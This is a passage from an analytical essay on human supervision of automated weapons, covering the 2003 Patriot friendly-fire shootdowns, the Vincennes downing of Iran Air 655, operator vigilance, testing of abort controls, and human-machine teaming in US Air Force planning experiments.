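Using fewer machines per person preserves the individual check, but it takes more people. With two drones each, a hundred drones need fifty operators per shift. It also gives up much of what armies want from swarms, because trained operators are expensive and the Pentagon hopes to deter enemies by using cheap drones in large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

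Narrower tasks make weapons easier to test as well as to supervise. If a force uses a weapon only where four conditions matter instead of ten, there are 625 combinations, and testing them all takes about ten hours at a minute each. A force could also let a large swarm search under group commands and arm only a few of the drones, so that an operator has time to check every attack. However, the narrow weapon is useless outside its conditions, and someone has to confirm that those conditions still hold when the fighting moves. The mostly unarmed swarm will lose some targets that an armed one could have hit immediately.

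Armies can also loosen the coupling, which is closer to Perrow's advice to redesign dangerous systems or shut them down. After the Patriot accidents, crews could halt their batteries, and CNAS credits them with preventing many more deaths. An army could add a similar safeguard to a swarm by sending one drone first and holding the rest until a person had seen the result. The attack would lose surprise, and the enemy's air defences would face one drone at a time, which defeats the purpose of attacking with ten at once. This disadvantage is serious against a defended missile battery but negligible against an undefended warehouse.

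## Supervising a single automated weapon

A warship's air-defence system in automatic mode is much easier to command than a swarm, because a trained crew oversees one machine with one kind of task. If supervision works anywhere, it should work here. Armed forces have decades of experience with such systems, including three well-documented disasters.

### The operator's task

For example, a frigate is escorting a tanker past a hostile coast. Before the ships come within range, the frigate's air-warfare officer enters a rule that lets the ship's air-defence system fire by itself, for the next two hours, at anything that approaches from the north, below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres per second. She switches the system to automatic mode and watches the screen. If the system begins to engage something she recognises as friendly, she can order it to hold fire, and some systems also let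 her abort an interceptor in flight.

According to MIT Technology Review, the officer at a Patriot battery's control station sees only the computer's conclusions, displayed as icons on a screen. The system sends coded challenges that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, a procedure called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare the Patriot operator to both an air traffic controller and a nuclear plant operator. She must track aircraft that she cannot direct while waiting for an event that demands a quick, precise response. She must then verify the launch, check where the missile is likely to land and make sure that the target isn't friendly.

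By then, people have already exercised most of the judgment, and the officer on watch mainly has to spot exceptions that nobody foresaw. Under the frigate's rule, a helicopter is too slow to be a target and a cruising airliner is too high, but a friendly jet flying home low and fast from the north would match. The officer can work this out the day before, when she has time to call the air force and agree on another route for its jets. If she first realizes it when the jet is on her screen, she may have less than a minute to act, as with an incoming missile. The engineers who wrote the software made other choices years earlier, such as treating height and speed as signs of a missile.

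### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its crew

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of SIPRI and the ICRC, sort the available measures into three groups. People can limit the weapon itself, control the surroundings in which they use it, or arrange how the crew and the machine interact. They can do some of this in design, some before an operation and some during it. For the frigate, the measures might look like this:

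| | In design | Before the watch | During the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Engages only airborne objects; interceptors destroy themselves if they lose the target | Sector, height, speed and two-hour limit | The rule expires by itself |
| Surroundings | | Notice telling civilian aircraft to stay away; separate route for friendly jets | Radio warnings to aircraft that come close |
| Crew and machine | Hold-fire switch; clear display; training | Orders on who may stop an engagement and when to leave automatic mode | Watching, and stopping a wrong engagement |

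Only the right-hand column depends on somebody noticing something in time, and even there the time limit works without anyone's attention.

Each group of controls can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. If an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its distant crew, the crew may be unable to intervene, so the weapon needs a narrower range of targets and a way to stop automatically. If a navy cannot keep civilian helicopters out of an area, it has to watch more closely. An army can't clear civilians from a town nearly as reliably as a navy can keep them out of a declared exclusion zone at sea.

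Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations call for measures from all three groups. They allow a narrow exception for weapons that attack only objects, where limits on the weapon and its surroundings may give enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. Weapons that attack people will probably always need live supervision or direct human control, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

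Proper supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. A single vehicle with one weapon therefore needs three people, because one operator cannot effectively watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine at the same time. A hundred such vehicles would need 201 people, compared with the single swarm commander at Fort Campbell. Software has taken over some of the watching since Murphy and Burke wrote, so the exact number matters less than the limit on what one operator can watch.

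### Can embedded judgment replace the last check?

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people control an autonomous weapon through a chain of judgments made throughout its life. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders set the area, the targets and the duration. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop engagements. The article says that operators have, in some ways, the least control of the three, and that a commander's constraints can provide more control than a last-minute intervention.

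In the frigate example, sending friendly jets home by another route prevents a whole class of mistakes, even when the officer is looking at something else, while a hold-fire switch prevents only the mistakes she notices.

Just Security still counts the operator as the final safeguard, but a navy short of sailors could use the same reasoning to do without an operator. Boulanin and colleagues would object, because in their view human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use.

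Much depends on how long the facts behind the earlier judgment remain true. Suppose that a harmless aircraft matching the frigate's rule strays into the northern sector once every 500 hours on average, at random. The chance that at least one does so while the system is switched on for t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/500)

The chance is 0.4% for a two-hour activation and 49% if the officer leaves the same rule running for two weeks. Even if she thought about the rule just as carefully in both cases, nobody should leave it unwatched for two weeks.

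A judgment made in design can also end up in a setting for which it was never meant. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because hardly anything harmless flies there and the system was meant for nuclear war. Patriot uses the same logic in much lower and more crowded air.

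Early studies found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war very confident in the mode and began to rely on it. He warned against this in 1992, without success. He also faults the mode for having few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence an engagement without abandoning automatic operation altogether.

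Embedded judgment can therefore replace the last check only if the target is easy to describe, the activation is short, and nothing that deserves protection can enter the area and match the description. A frigate in empty ocean comes close to meeting these conditions, but one near an air route does not. In that case, somebody must be able to notice when an engagement has become unlawful.

### Why watching fails

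People are bad at supervising automated weapons, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

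Bainbridge drew on older research into vigilance. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, studying the problems of British radar operators, had people watch a pointer that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if very little happens.

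Very little happens at most air-defence consoles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reported that about sixty Patriot batteries were in the field for thirty days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas they defended. That averages one missile per battery every 200 days. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day. The following year Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep them vigilant at the right time.

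A reliable machine makes the problem worse, because people watch a system less closely the more they trust it. Patriot crews had good reason to trust theirs, since they engaged all nine missiles and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Bainbridge also worried that supervisors would lose skills they don't practise. A supervisor has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than the person who used to do the job by hand. For twelve years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". The Army could have avoided this loss, because its choice about training caused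 it at least as much as the automation did.

Taking over also takes time, and the supervisor of a missile battery may have only seconds to understand the situation and act. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice had blocked the speed sensors. The pilots never worked out what the aircraft was doing, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Boulanin and colleagues cite the crash as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has only been monitoring a system cannot regain an understanding of the situation fast enough.

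According to Boulanin and colleagues, people stay far more alert when searching for something than when monitoring, so a good interface gives the operator an active part. At airports, for example, software inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. An air-defence unit would have to be more careful, since a fake missile could set off a real launch if the battery were in automatic mode. The unit could insert fake missiles on a simulator or with the launchers disconnected.

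Training also helps. Hawley wants operators to know how the weapon behaves in its intended surroundings, when to trust it, what risks it poses in battle and how to handle rare cases. He says that an untrained operator is just "a warm body" at the console. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in.

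### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew that shot down the British Tornado on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003 (some accounts say 24 March) were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry says that they sent an IFF challenge and got no response. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

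Most of the causes lay outside the control station. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the IFF had failed, that the criteria programmed into Patriot for identifying anti-radiation missiles were wide, and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected a power failure in the IFF, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

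The battery was also operating in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

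This crew could have vetoed the launch by holding their fire. They examined the track and had time to act, but they had little chance of recognising the error because the symbol and the lack of an IFF response both pointed to a missile. They also had a strong reason not to wait, since a real missile might have killed them. A veto can do little good when the operators' only evidence comes from the machine that made the mistake.

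Commanders responded by adding a check, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person returned them to "ready". Requiring someone to act before a launch ought to be safer than relying on someone to veto it.

The new check failed on 2 April. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The order authorised and set off the launch that destroyed the US Navy F/A-18, although the director meant only to prepare the launchers and had not judged that anything should be attacked.

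Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but this last chance to intervene did not save the pilot. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", which supports Hawley's view. The abort control let the Army hold an operator responsible, but it was unreasonable to teach people to trust a machine and then blame one of them for failing to distrust it within seconds.

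The friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the rate unacceptable at 18% of engagements, or two out of eleven. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, two losses come to about one in 20,000. The rate per sortie is a better measure of a pilot's risk on a given flight, but the 18% is much more relevant to a supervisor deciding whether to allow a launch, because it measures how often launches were mistakes.

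The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, similar to the separate route for the frigate's jets. But it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design. A crew approving each launch by hand could have made fewer mistakes in 2003, when enemy missiles were rare, but might be overwhelmed in a war with dozens of missiles arriving together.

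### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser made the opposite mistake by acting against the machine's correct data. On 3 July the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles and destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

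Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, compared the crew's reports with the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian code. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield. As the airliner came closer, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the captain, who had less than four minutes to decide while also fighting a gun battle, ordered the launch.

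The crew misread Aegis, and the display made that easy. The large screens did not show altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. To see that the airliner was climbing, someone had to remember an earlier number and compare the two. Fogarty also thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had unconsciously distorted how people read the data. Boulanin and colleagues treat the case as an example of "under-trust", or relying too little on an autonomous system, but the term fits only loosely because nothing suggests that the crew doubted Aegis in general.

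The captain had to authorise the Aegis launch that day, but requiring human approval did not save the airliner. People who are free to disregard a machine may do so even when it is right. An automatic rule like the frigate's, limited to low and fast objects, would have excluded a climbing airliner. That doesn't prove automatic mode would have been safer, because a captain who expected an attack by fighters might have switched on a much wider rule. Even so, anyone who adds a human decision to a weapon system has to count the errors it introduces as well as the errors it prevents.

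The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a second source of information, such as a working link to headquarters. The Vincennes crew had correct information but needed it in a form they could read under fire, and Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens. More power to intervene would not have helped either crew.

### Have override and abort controls been tested?

Much therefore depends on the interface, the screens, switches and software that a crew uses to monitor a weapon and stop it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) says that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is easy to use and operators are trained to use it. She expects AI to make both conditions harder to meet. Weapons that keep learning can behave in ways their operators were not trained to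 expect, and displays that try to explain an AI system's conclusions add complications.

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether such controls work. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that meaningful human control is "not yet a validated interface". Their roadmap schedules tests of override, intervention and abort mechanisms, with actual operators in realistic missions, for 2029–2030. They want work on explaining and assuring the AI to come first, because an operator cannot meaningfully override a decision she can't inspect. They also insist that the override command must get through on the connection the weapon would have in battle, since otherwise the study tests an interface that will fail as soon as an enemy jams the link.

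Fortiss offers itself as a partner for this work, so it has some interest in pointing out the gap, and its researchers cannot know what armed forces have tested in secret. The claim also applies more to some weapons than to others. Patriot crews have had an abort control for decades, and the Army learned a good deal about its weaknesses in 2003. The white paper is most convincing about newer weapons that use machine learning and communicate with their operators by radio.

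Waiting until 2029 seems unnecessary, though. Boulanin and colleagues already recommended in 2020 that armed forces run trials with users before buying a weapon, to check whether the planned form of human control works in practice. Directive 3000.09 also requires testing, and the UN expert group's draft of December 2025 called for users to be able to deactivate a weapon in time. Doing so in time is the difficult part, and a technician's check that the switch works does not test whether users can.

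For example, the frigate's interceptor might take ten seconds to reach its target. If the officer needs six seconds to notice that something is wrong, three to decide and one to press the switch, the interceptor reaches its target just as she sends the command. On a ship the command arrives almost at once, but with a remote weapon the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

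A small trial could expose a bad interface. If operators fail to stop a wrong engagement half the time, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure. Showing that an interface is good takes a larger trial. Even if thirty operators each stop one wrong engagement, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trial should also include plenty of correct engagements, and the wrong one should come several hours into a dull watch, because an operator who knows it is due in the next ten minutes will be far more alert than she would be at sea.

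## Human-machine teaming: what it is and how it differs from supervision

In what armed forces call human-machine teaming, a person and a machine both contribute to the finished work. For example, a planner working out how to attack a warehouse asks software for options, rejects some, adds a fact that the software lacked and asks again. A frigate's air-warfare officer who writes a rule, switches the missile system to automatic mode and watches for exceptions is supervising instead.

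*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes what a machine would have to do to count as a teammate.

### What makes a team

An older account starts from how people coordinate with one another. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for "joint activity".

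- A basic compact: the parties agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to prevent breakdowns. Anyone who means to drop out has to signal it.
- Mutual predictability: each party can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan its own actions.
- Mutual directability: each party can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- Common ground: the parties share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand one another's messages.

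A shared display does not by itself give a team common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to make sure.

The National Academies committee adds interdependence, meaning that the members have different roles and each needs the others' work to reach a common goal. This excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map, however much he relies on them. It also excludes people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders. Non-humans can still qualify, since armies have long worked with dogs, and members need not be equals. The committee treats who controls whom as a separate question from whether there is a team, so an officer can team with software and keep full authority over the strike.

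Combining the two accounts gives four tests: a shared goal, interdependence, mutual predictability and the ability to redirect each other. A machine can pass the last test with a simple warning, as when software alerts a planner that her flight path crosses a hospital in time for her to move it.

A good supervisor's console already meets half of these tests. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked above all that users be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and that they be able to redirect it easily. The frigate's officer needs both, but in a team the machine also has to anticipate what she needs and adjust to her.

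That second half is hard to build. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation then existing or on the horizon could fully enter the compact that people have with one another, and in 2022 the National Academies found that AI was still well short of being an effective teammate. Both assessments predate today's language models, which can follow a conversation far better. But Klein and colleagues also pointed out that the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it can be for the user to predict, and better models don't remove that conflict.

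People also adapt to the machine, sometimes for the worse. The National Academies describe an experiment in which software replaced one member of a three-person crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English but didn't anticipate what its crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. They then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. The same research found that software that coordinated well could subtly coach the people around it to do the same.

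### Which systems qualify?

A targeting assistant that scores buildings and sends an analyst a ranked list provides decision support but does not form a team with her. The analyst depends on the list, but the software can produce the next one without any input from her. She can reject an entry, but that doesn't redirect the software if it never receives her reasons. The system would be closer to a team if her rejection of a farm machinery depot made the software search for other depots on the list, and if it alerted her when she asked for something outside its training.

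Crewed fighters with uncrewed wingmen are a better candidate. In July 2025 the U.S. Air Force's *human machine teaming* news page reported that the service was flying "autonomous collaborative platforms" alongside crewed aircraft, and Australia has developed one, the Ghost Bat. Suppose the wingman flies ahead with a radar while the pilot stays back with the missiles. They share a mission that neither can complete alone. Each has to predict the other's turns to avoid a collision. The pilot can send the wingman elsewhere, and the wingman can warn her away from an enemy radar.

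That example passes all four tests, at least while the aircraft are flying and searching. If the pilot then lets the wingman choose and attack targets within a set area, she supervises an autonomous weapon for that part of the mission. If she has four wingmen instead of one, each gets less of her attention, so the fan-out limit applies.

Teaming also depends on the pilot accepting the AI. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which one pilot switched his assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

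A language-model planning aid meets three tests of teaming fairly well: the planner can tell it the commander's aim in plain English, she can supply facts and priorities it lacks as it drafts plans towards that aim, and she can redirect it with a sentence. It does worse on predictability, since a small change in wording can change its answer. It may also be unable to notice that she is exhausted or has skipped a paragraph, as a human colleague across the table would.

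The wingman and the planning aid therefore count as teaming in the ordinary sense, unlike the ranked list, because both sides contribute and adjust. Neither system meets the full standard that people set for one another. Klein and colleagues expected this shortfall and imagined that machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and missing nuance.

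### One lorry under both arrangements

Suppose a well-drilling rig with its mast folded down parks behind a warehouse every night, and software has misclassified it as a rocket carrier.

Suppose an officer is supervising a loitering weapon, which circles until it finds a target. She sends it to a square area two kilometres across and permits it to attack rocket carriers there between midnight and one o'clock, when staff at the warehouse there have gone home. At 00:40 a symbol appears on her screen and the weapon begins its dive, having mistaken a drilling rig for a rocket carrier. She has fifteen seconds of video to recognise the rig and press the abort switch.

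Under teaming, a planner works from six to nine in the evening with a planning program and the same sensor data. The vehicle is a drilling rig, but the program identifies it as a probable rocket carrier and proposes three ways to destroy it. When she asks which would harm the fewest people, it recommends a smaller warhead. When she mentions that bakery vans use the road from four in the morning, it moves the strike to two. Each exchange improves the plan, but none addresses whether the vehicle is a rocket carrier.

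However, the planner also had three hours to ask what else the vehicle might be. The program could then have found a daylight picture with the mast raised.

| | Supervising one automated weapon | Teaming with planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the options | The officer, beforehand, by limiting target type, area and time | Often the software, in its first draft, which the planner then revises |
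| When the person contributes | Mostly before activation, then briefly if something looks wrong | Throughout |
| What the person sees | Symbols or video of what the weapon is doing | Descriptions and options that answer her own questions |
| How an error shows itself | As an event, when the weapon heads for the wrong thing | As a plausible premise that several options share |
| What intervening means | Pressing a switch within seconds | Questioning the premise, and perhaps discarding hours of work |

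The three-factor test for a human check shows where each arrangement is weak. With invented numbers, the supervisor examines 90% of wrong engagements, recognises half of those as wrong and acts in time on 30% of the ones she recognises, so she stops about 14% of all wrong engagements. The planner questions the premise in only 30% of cases, but she recognises 80% of the errors in those cases and has time to act on 95% of the ones she recognises, so she stops about 23%.

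The planner is weakest on the first factor, which is also the easiest to improve. If the program had to prompt her at the start to say what else the vehicle could be, and she then examined 70% of wrong premises, she would stop about 53% of them. A similar prompt would do little for the supervisor during the attack, because her main problem is that she has only fifteen seconds.

A single strike can include both teaming and supervision. The planner might spend the evening working with the program and then supervise the weapon that carries out the plan. She would know far more about the site than an officer who had only read the order, but she would also expect to see a rocket carrier.

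### Centaurs and minotaurs

Writers disagree about who leads such a team. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the image of the team as a centaur, with a human head on a horse's body. In this view, people direct the machines, and the pair does better than either alone because machines are fast and good with data, while people cope better with surprises and moral dilemmas. According to *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017), the Pentagon's "third offset strategy" for keeping its technological lead treated several kinds of human-machine cooperation as forms of the centaur.

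Scharre's model case is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) explains that the gun can engage targets without human supervision, but that doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

The best objection to the centaur model is that it assumes the human leads. Sparrow and Henschke argue that if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine, the machine is effectively in charge. They suspect that this is true of C-RAM, though they give no figures on how often its operators refuse to fire. Even without those figures, the burden of proof should be on an army that calls its gun crew a centaur to show that the crew refuses wrong engagements.

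Sparrow and Henschke propose the minotaur instead, with a bull's head on a human body. They observe that AI is advancing faster at mental tasks, such as identifying and ranking targets, than robots are at physical ones, such as loading a gun or clearing a building. Armies will therefore find it easier to replace people who make decisions than those who do physical work. Because the side that decides faster tends to win, they argue, competition will push armies towards teams in which machines direct humans.

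In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices show workers what to collect and where to find it. An algorithm also decides where the goods are stored, so the workers couldn't find them without the devices. A gun crew that loads shells for targets chosen by software is in much the same position, and an infantry squad whose headsets mark threats might eventually be too. A soldier who ignores a reliable warning puts the others at risk, so soldiers gradually come to treat the software's advice as an order.

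The two philosophers worry that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die, and that bereaved parents will not know whom to blame. But they find it hard to state these objections without also condemning human generals, who sometimes sacrifice soldiers for reasons the soldiers never hear. They think the case for minotaurs is strong if minotaurs win battles and save friendly lives.

They concede that the contrast is overstated and depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. The gun crew and its targeting program form a minotaur, but if a general sets the program's objectives, the larger system that includes her looks like a centaur.

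A more serious problem with the minotaur argument is that following advice is not the same as obeying orders. A commander who follows her lawyer's advice 99 times out of 100 is not under the lawyer's command if she would refuse the hundredth time, when the advice is wrong. Careful and passive commanders would both often agree with a good adviser, and would differ only in what they did when the adviser made a mistake. Sparrow and Henschke's prediction may still come true, but a high approval rate would not prove it.

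Their examples also suit some targets much better than others. They suggest that every enemy submarine or tank in a given area may be a legitimate target, so software could choose among them. A warehouse that might hold rockets needs a kind of assessment that this reasoning doesn't cover.

### Handlers, dogs and tools

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks the centaur is a misleading image of human-machine teaming. Because a centaur is one creature, it suggests that the machine merely extends the person's will, but the systems that worry people most can act on their own and against what their users intended. He proposes the military dog and its handler as a better starting point. The handler can't know what the dog is thinking or be certain what it will do. She trusts it because she has trained with it and has a sense of when it may misbehave, and she is responsible for the decision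 to let it off the leash.

Armies usually buy a finished system and then train people to use it. Wood wants the future handlers present while developers train the AI, so that the handlers can see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. Wood also wants them to help diagnose faults after a mission and have a say in any retraining. In the field, a handler would have to stop any strike that they thought risked too much civilian harm.

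Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Unlike a dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. The warning signs also differ, because dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy and AI through bad data or enemy interference. Handlers might also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He suggests keeping the same AI program and loading it into replaceable vehicles, so that handlers don't lose their partner when they lose a vehicle.

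The analogy's main gap is the lack of a way for the handler to develop a feel for the machine. A dog gives warnings, such as stiffening or hesitating, and its handler finds out within minutes whether it was right. The user of an opaque classifier often gets no such warning or feedback. A dog also has one handler, whereas a targeting program may have thousands of users, few of whom can attend its training. Wood's proposal therefore works best for a small unit with its own drones.

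His claim about responsibility has a similar limit. It is fair to hold a handler responsible for releasing a dog she knew was nervous. But if someone has poisoned the training data of a program used by a whole army, its handler may have had no way of knowing. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot accident of 2003 shows how easily the last person in the chain can be blamed.

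The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects describing machines as teammates. The National Academies quote his worry that users of a supposed perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

He is right that no machine can take a share of the blame, and that calling software a colleague may encourage people to expect loyalty or common sense from it. But the word "tool" can also mislead. When planning software drafts the first three options, it affects which options the planner sees, and a planner who thinks of it as a passive instrument may not ask what it left out. Wood considers it risky, perhaps even negligent, to treat an opaque and unpredictable system like a hammer.

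Shneiderman could reply that a supertool is much more than a hammer, and that people can learn to distrust a tool too. That seems sound, and it leaves less to dispute than the labels "tool", "dog" and "teammate" suggest. He wants people in control, Wood wants handlers in charge, and the National Academies say a teammate need not have equal authority. An officer can be legally in charge of any of the three and still approve a plan built on a false premise.

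### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team watched crews match identified targets with the best available weapons unaided, then built software to do the same job. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also reports that the software took less than ten seconds per recommendation and that its accuracy was "on par" with people's.

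Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Air Force team that ran the experiment, later gave The War Zone a less enthusiastic assessment. He said the algorithm generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crew took sixteen minutes to generate three, but the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For instance, software might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future to catch such problems.

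Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Nobody can examine 300 ways of attacking one target in a few minutes, and a commander needs only one good one. She will look at the options the software ranks highest, so the ranking largely determines what she chooses. Henley also mentions that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a longer list would not help a planner identify the three in ten recommendations that are faulty.

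In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel had the harder task of producing whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or a plan for moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

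Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most were used to air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about twenty pages, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and producing courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards an executable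 plan.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the typical human result, which makes the machines look better. The 97% is also weak evidence about Claude's cloud problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather, though organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields. A viable plan is not necessarily lawful. Ohlund's list of what the tools considered includes risk, fuel, timing and routes, but not expected harm to civilians.

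Even so, the result is a serious argument for using the software. On problems like these, a crew that accepted the best tool's plans without checking them would have had a flawed plan 3% of the time, compared with 52% for a crew working alone. If the tool did as well on real problems, the force would be better off than before even if human checks caught no errors, at least on the measure the Air Force used.

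The check matters more when the data are messier. If viability fell from 97% to 70%, a hundred plans would contain thirty flawed ones instead of three, and the crew might already be used to accepting the plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. This is teaming in the proper sense, because she expected to finish the work herself, and her trust in the tools grew as she used them.

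None of the published accounts reports how often people caught the machines' errors. Air Force researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in the second experiment, so they may know more than they have released. The published results mainly compare the speed and quality of plans produced by people and by software. Measuring how well the team catches errors would also require knowing what share of flawed plans operators rejected and what share of sound plans they rejected by mistake. A tool that is right 97% of the time produces only about thirty flawed plans in a thousand, so the Air Force would learn faster by deliberately inserting flawed plans for operators to review.

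### A simulated team

An hour-long experiment also can't show how trust and authority shift as a team works together over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to model this on a computer. Their program tracks six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared picture of the situation, the person's trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. Each changes according to an equation. The one for the AI's authority is:

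rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

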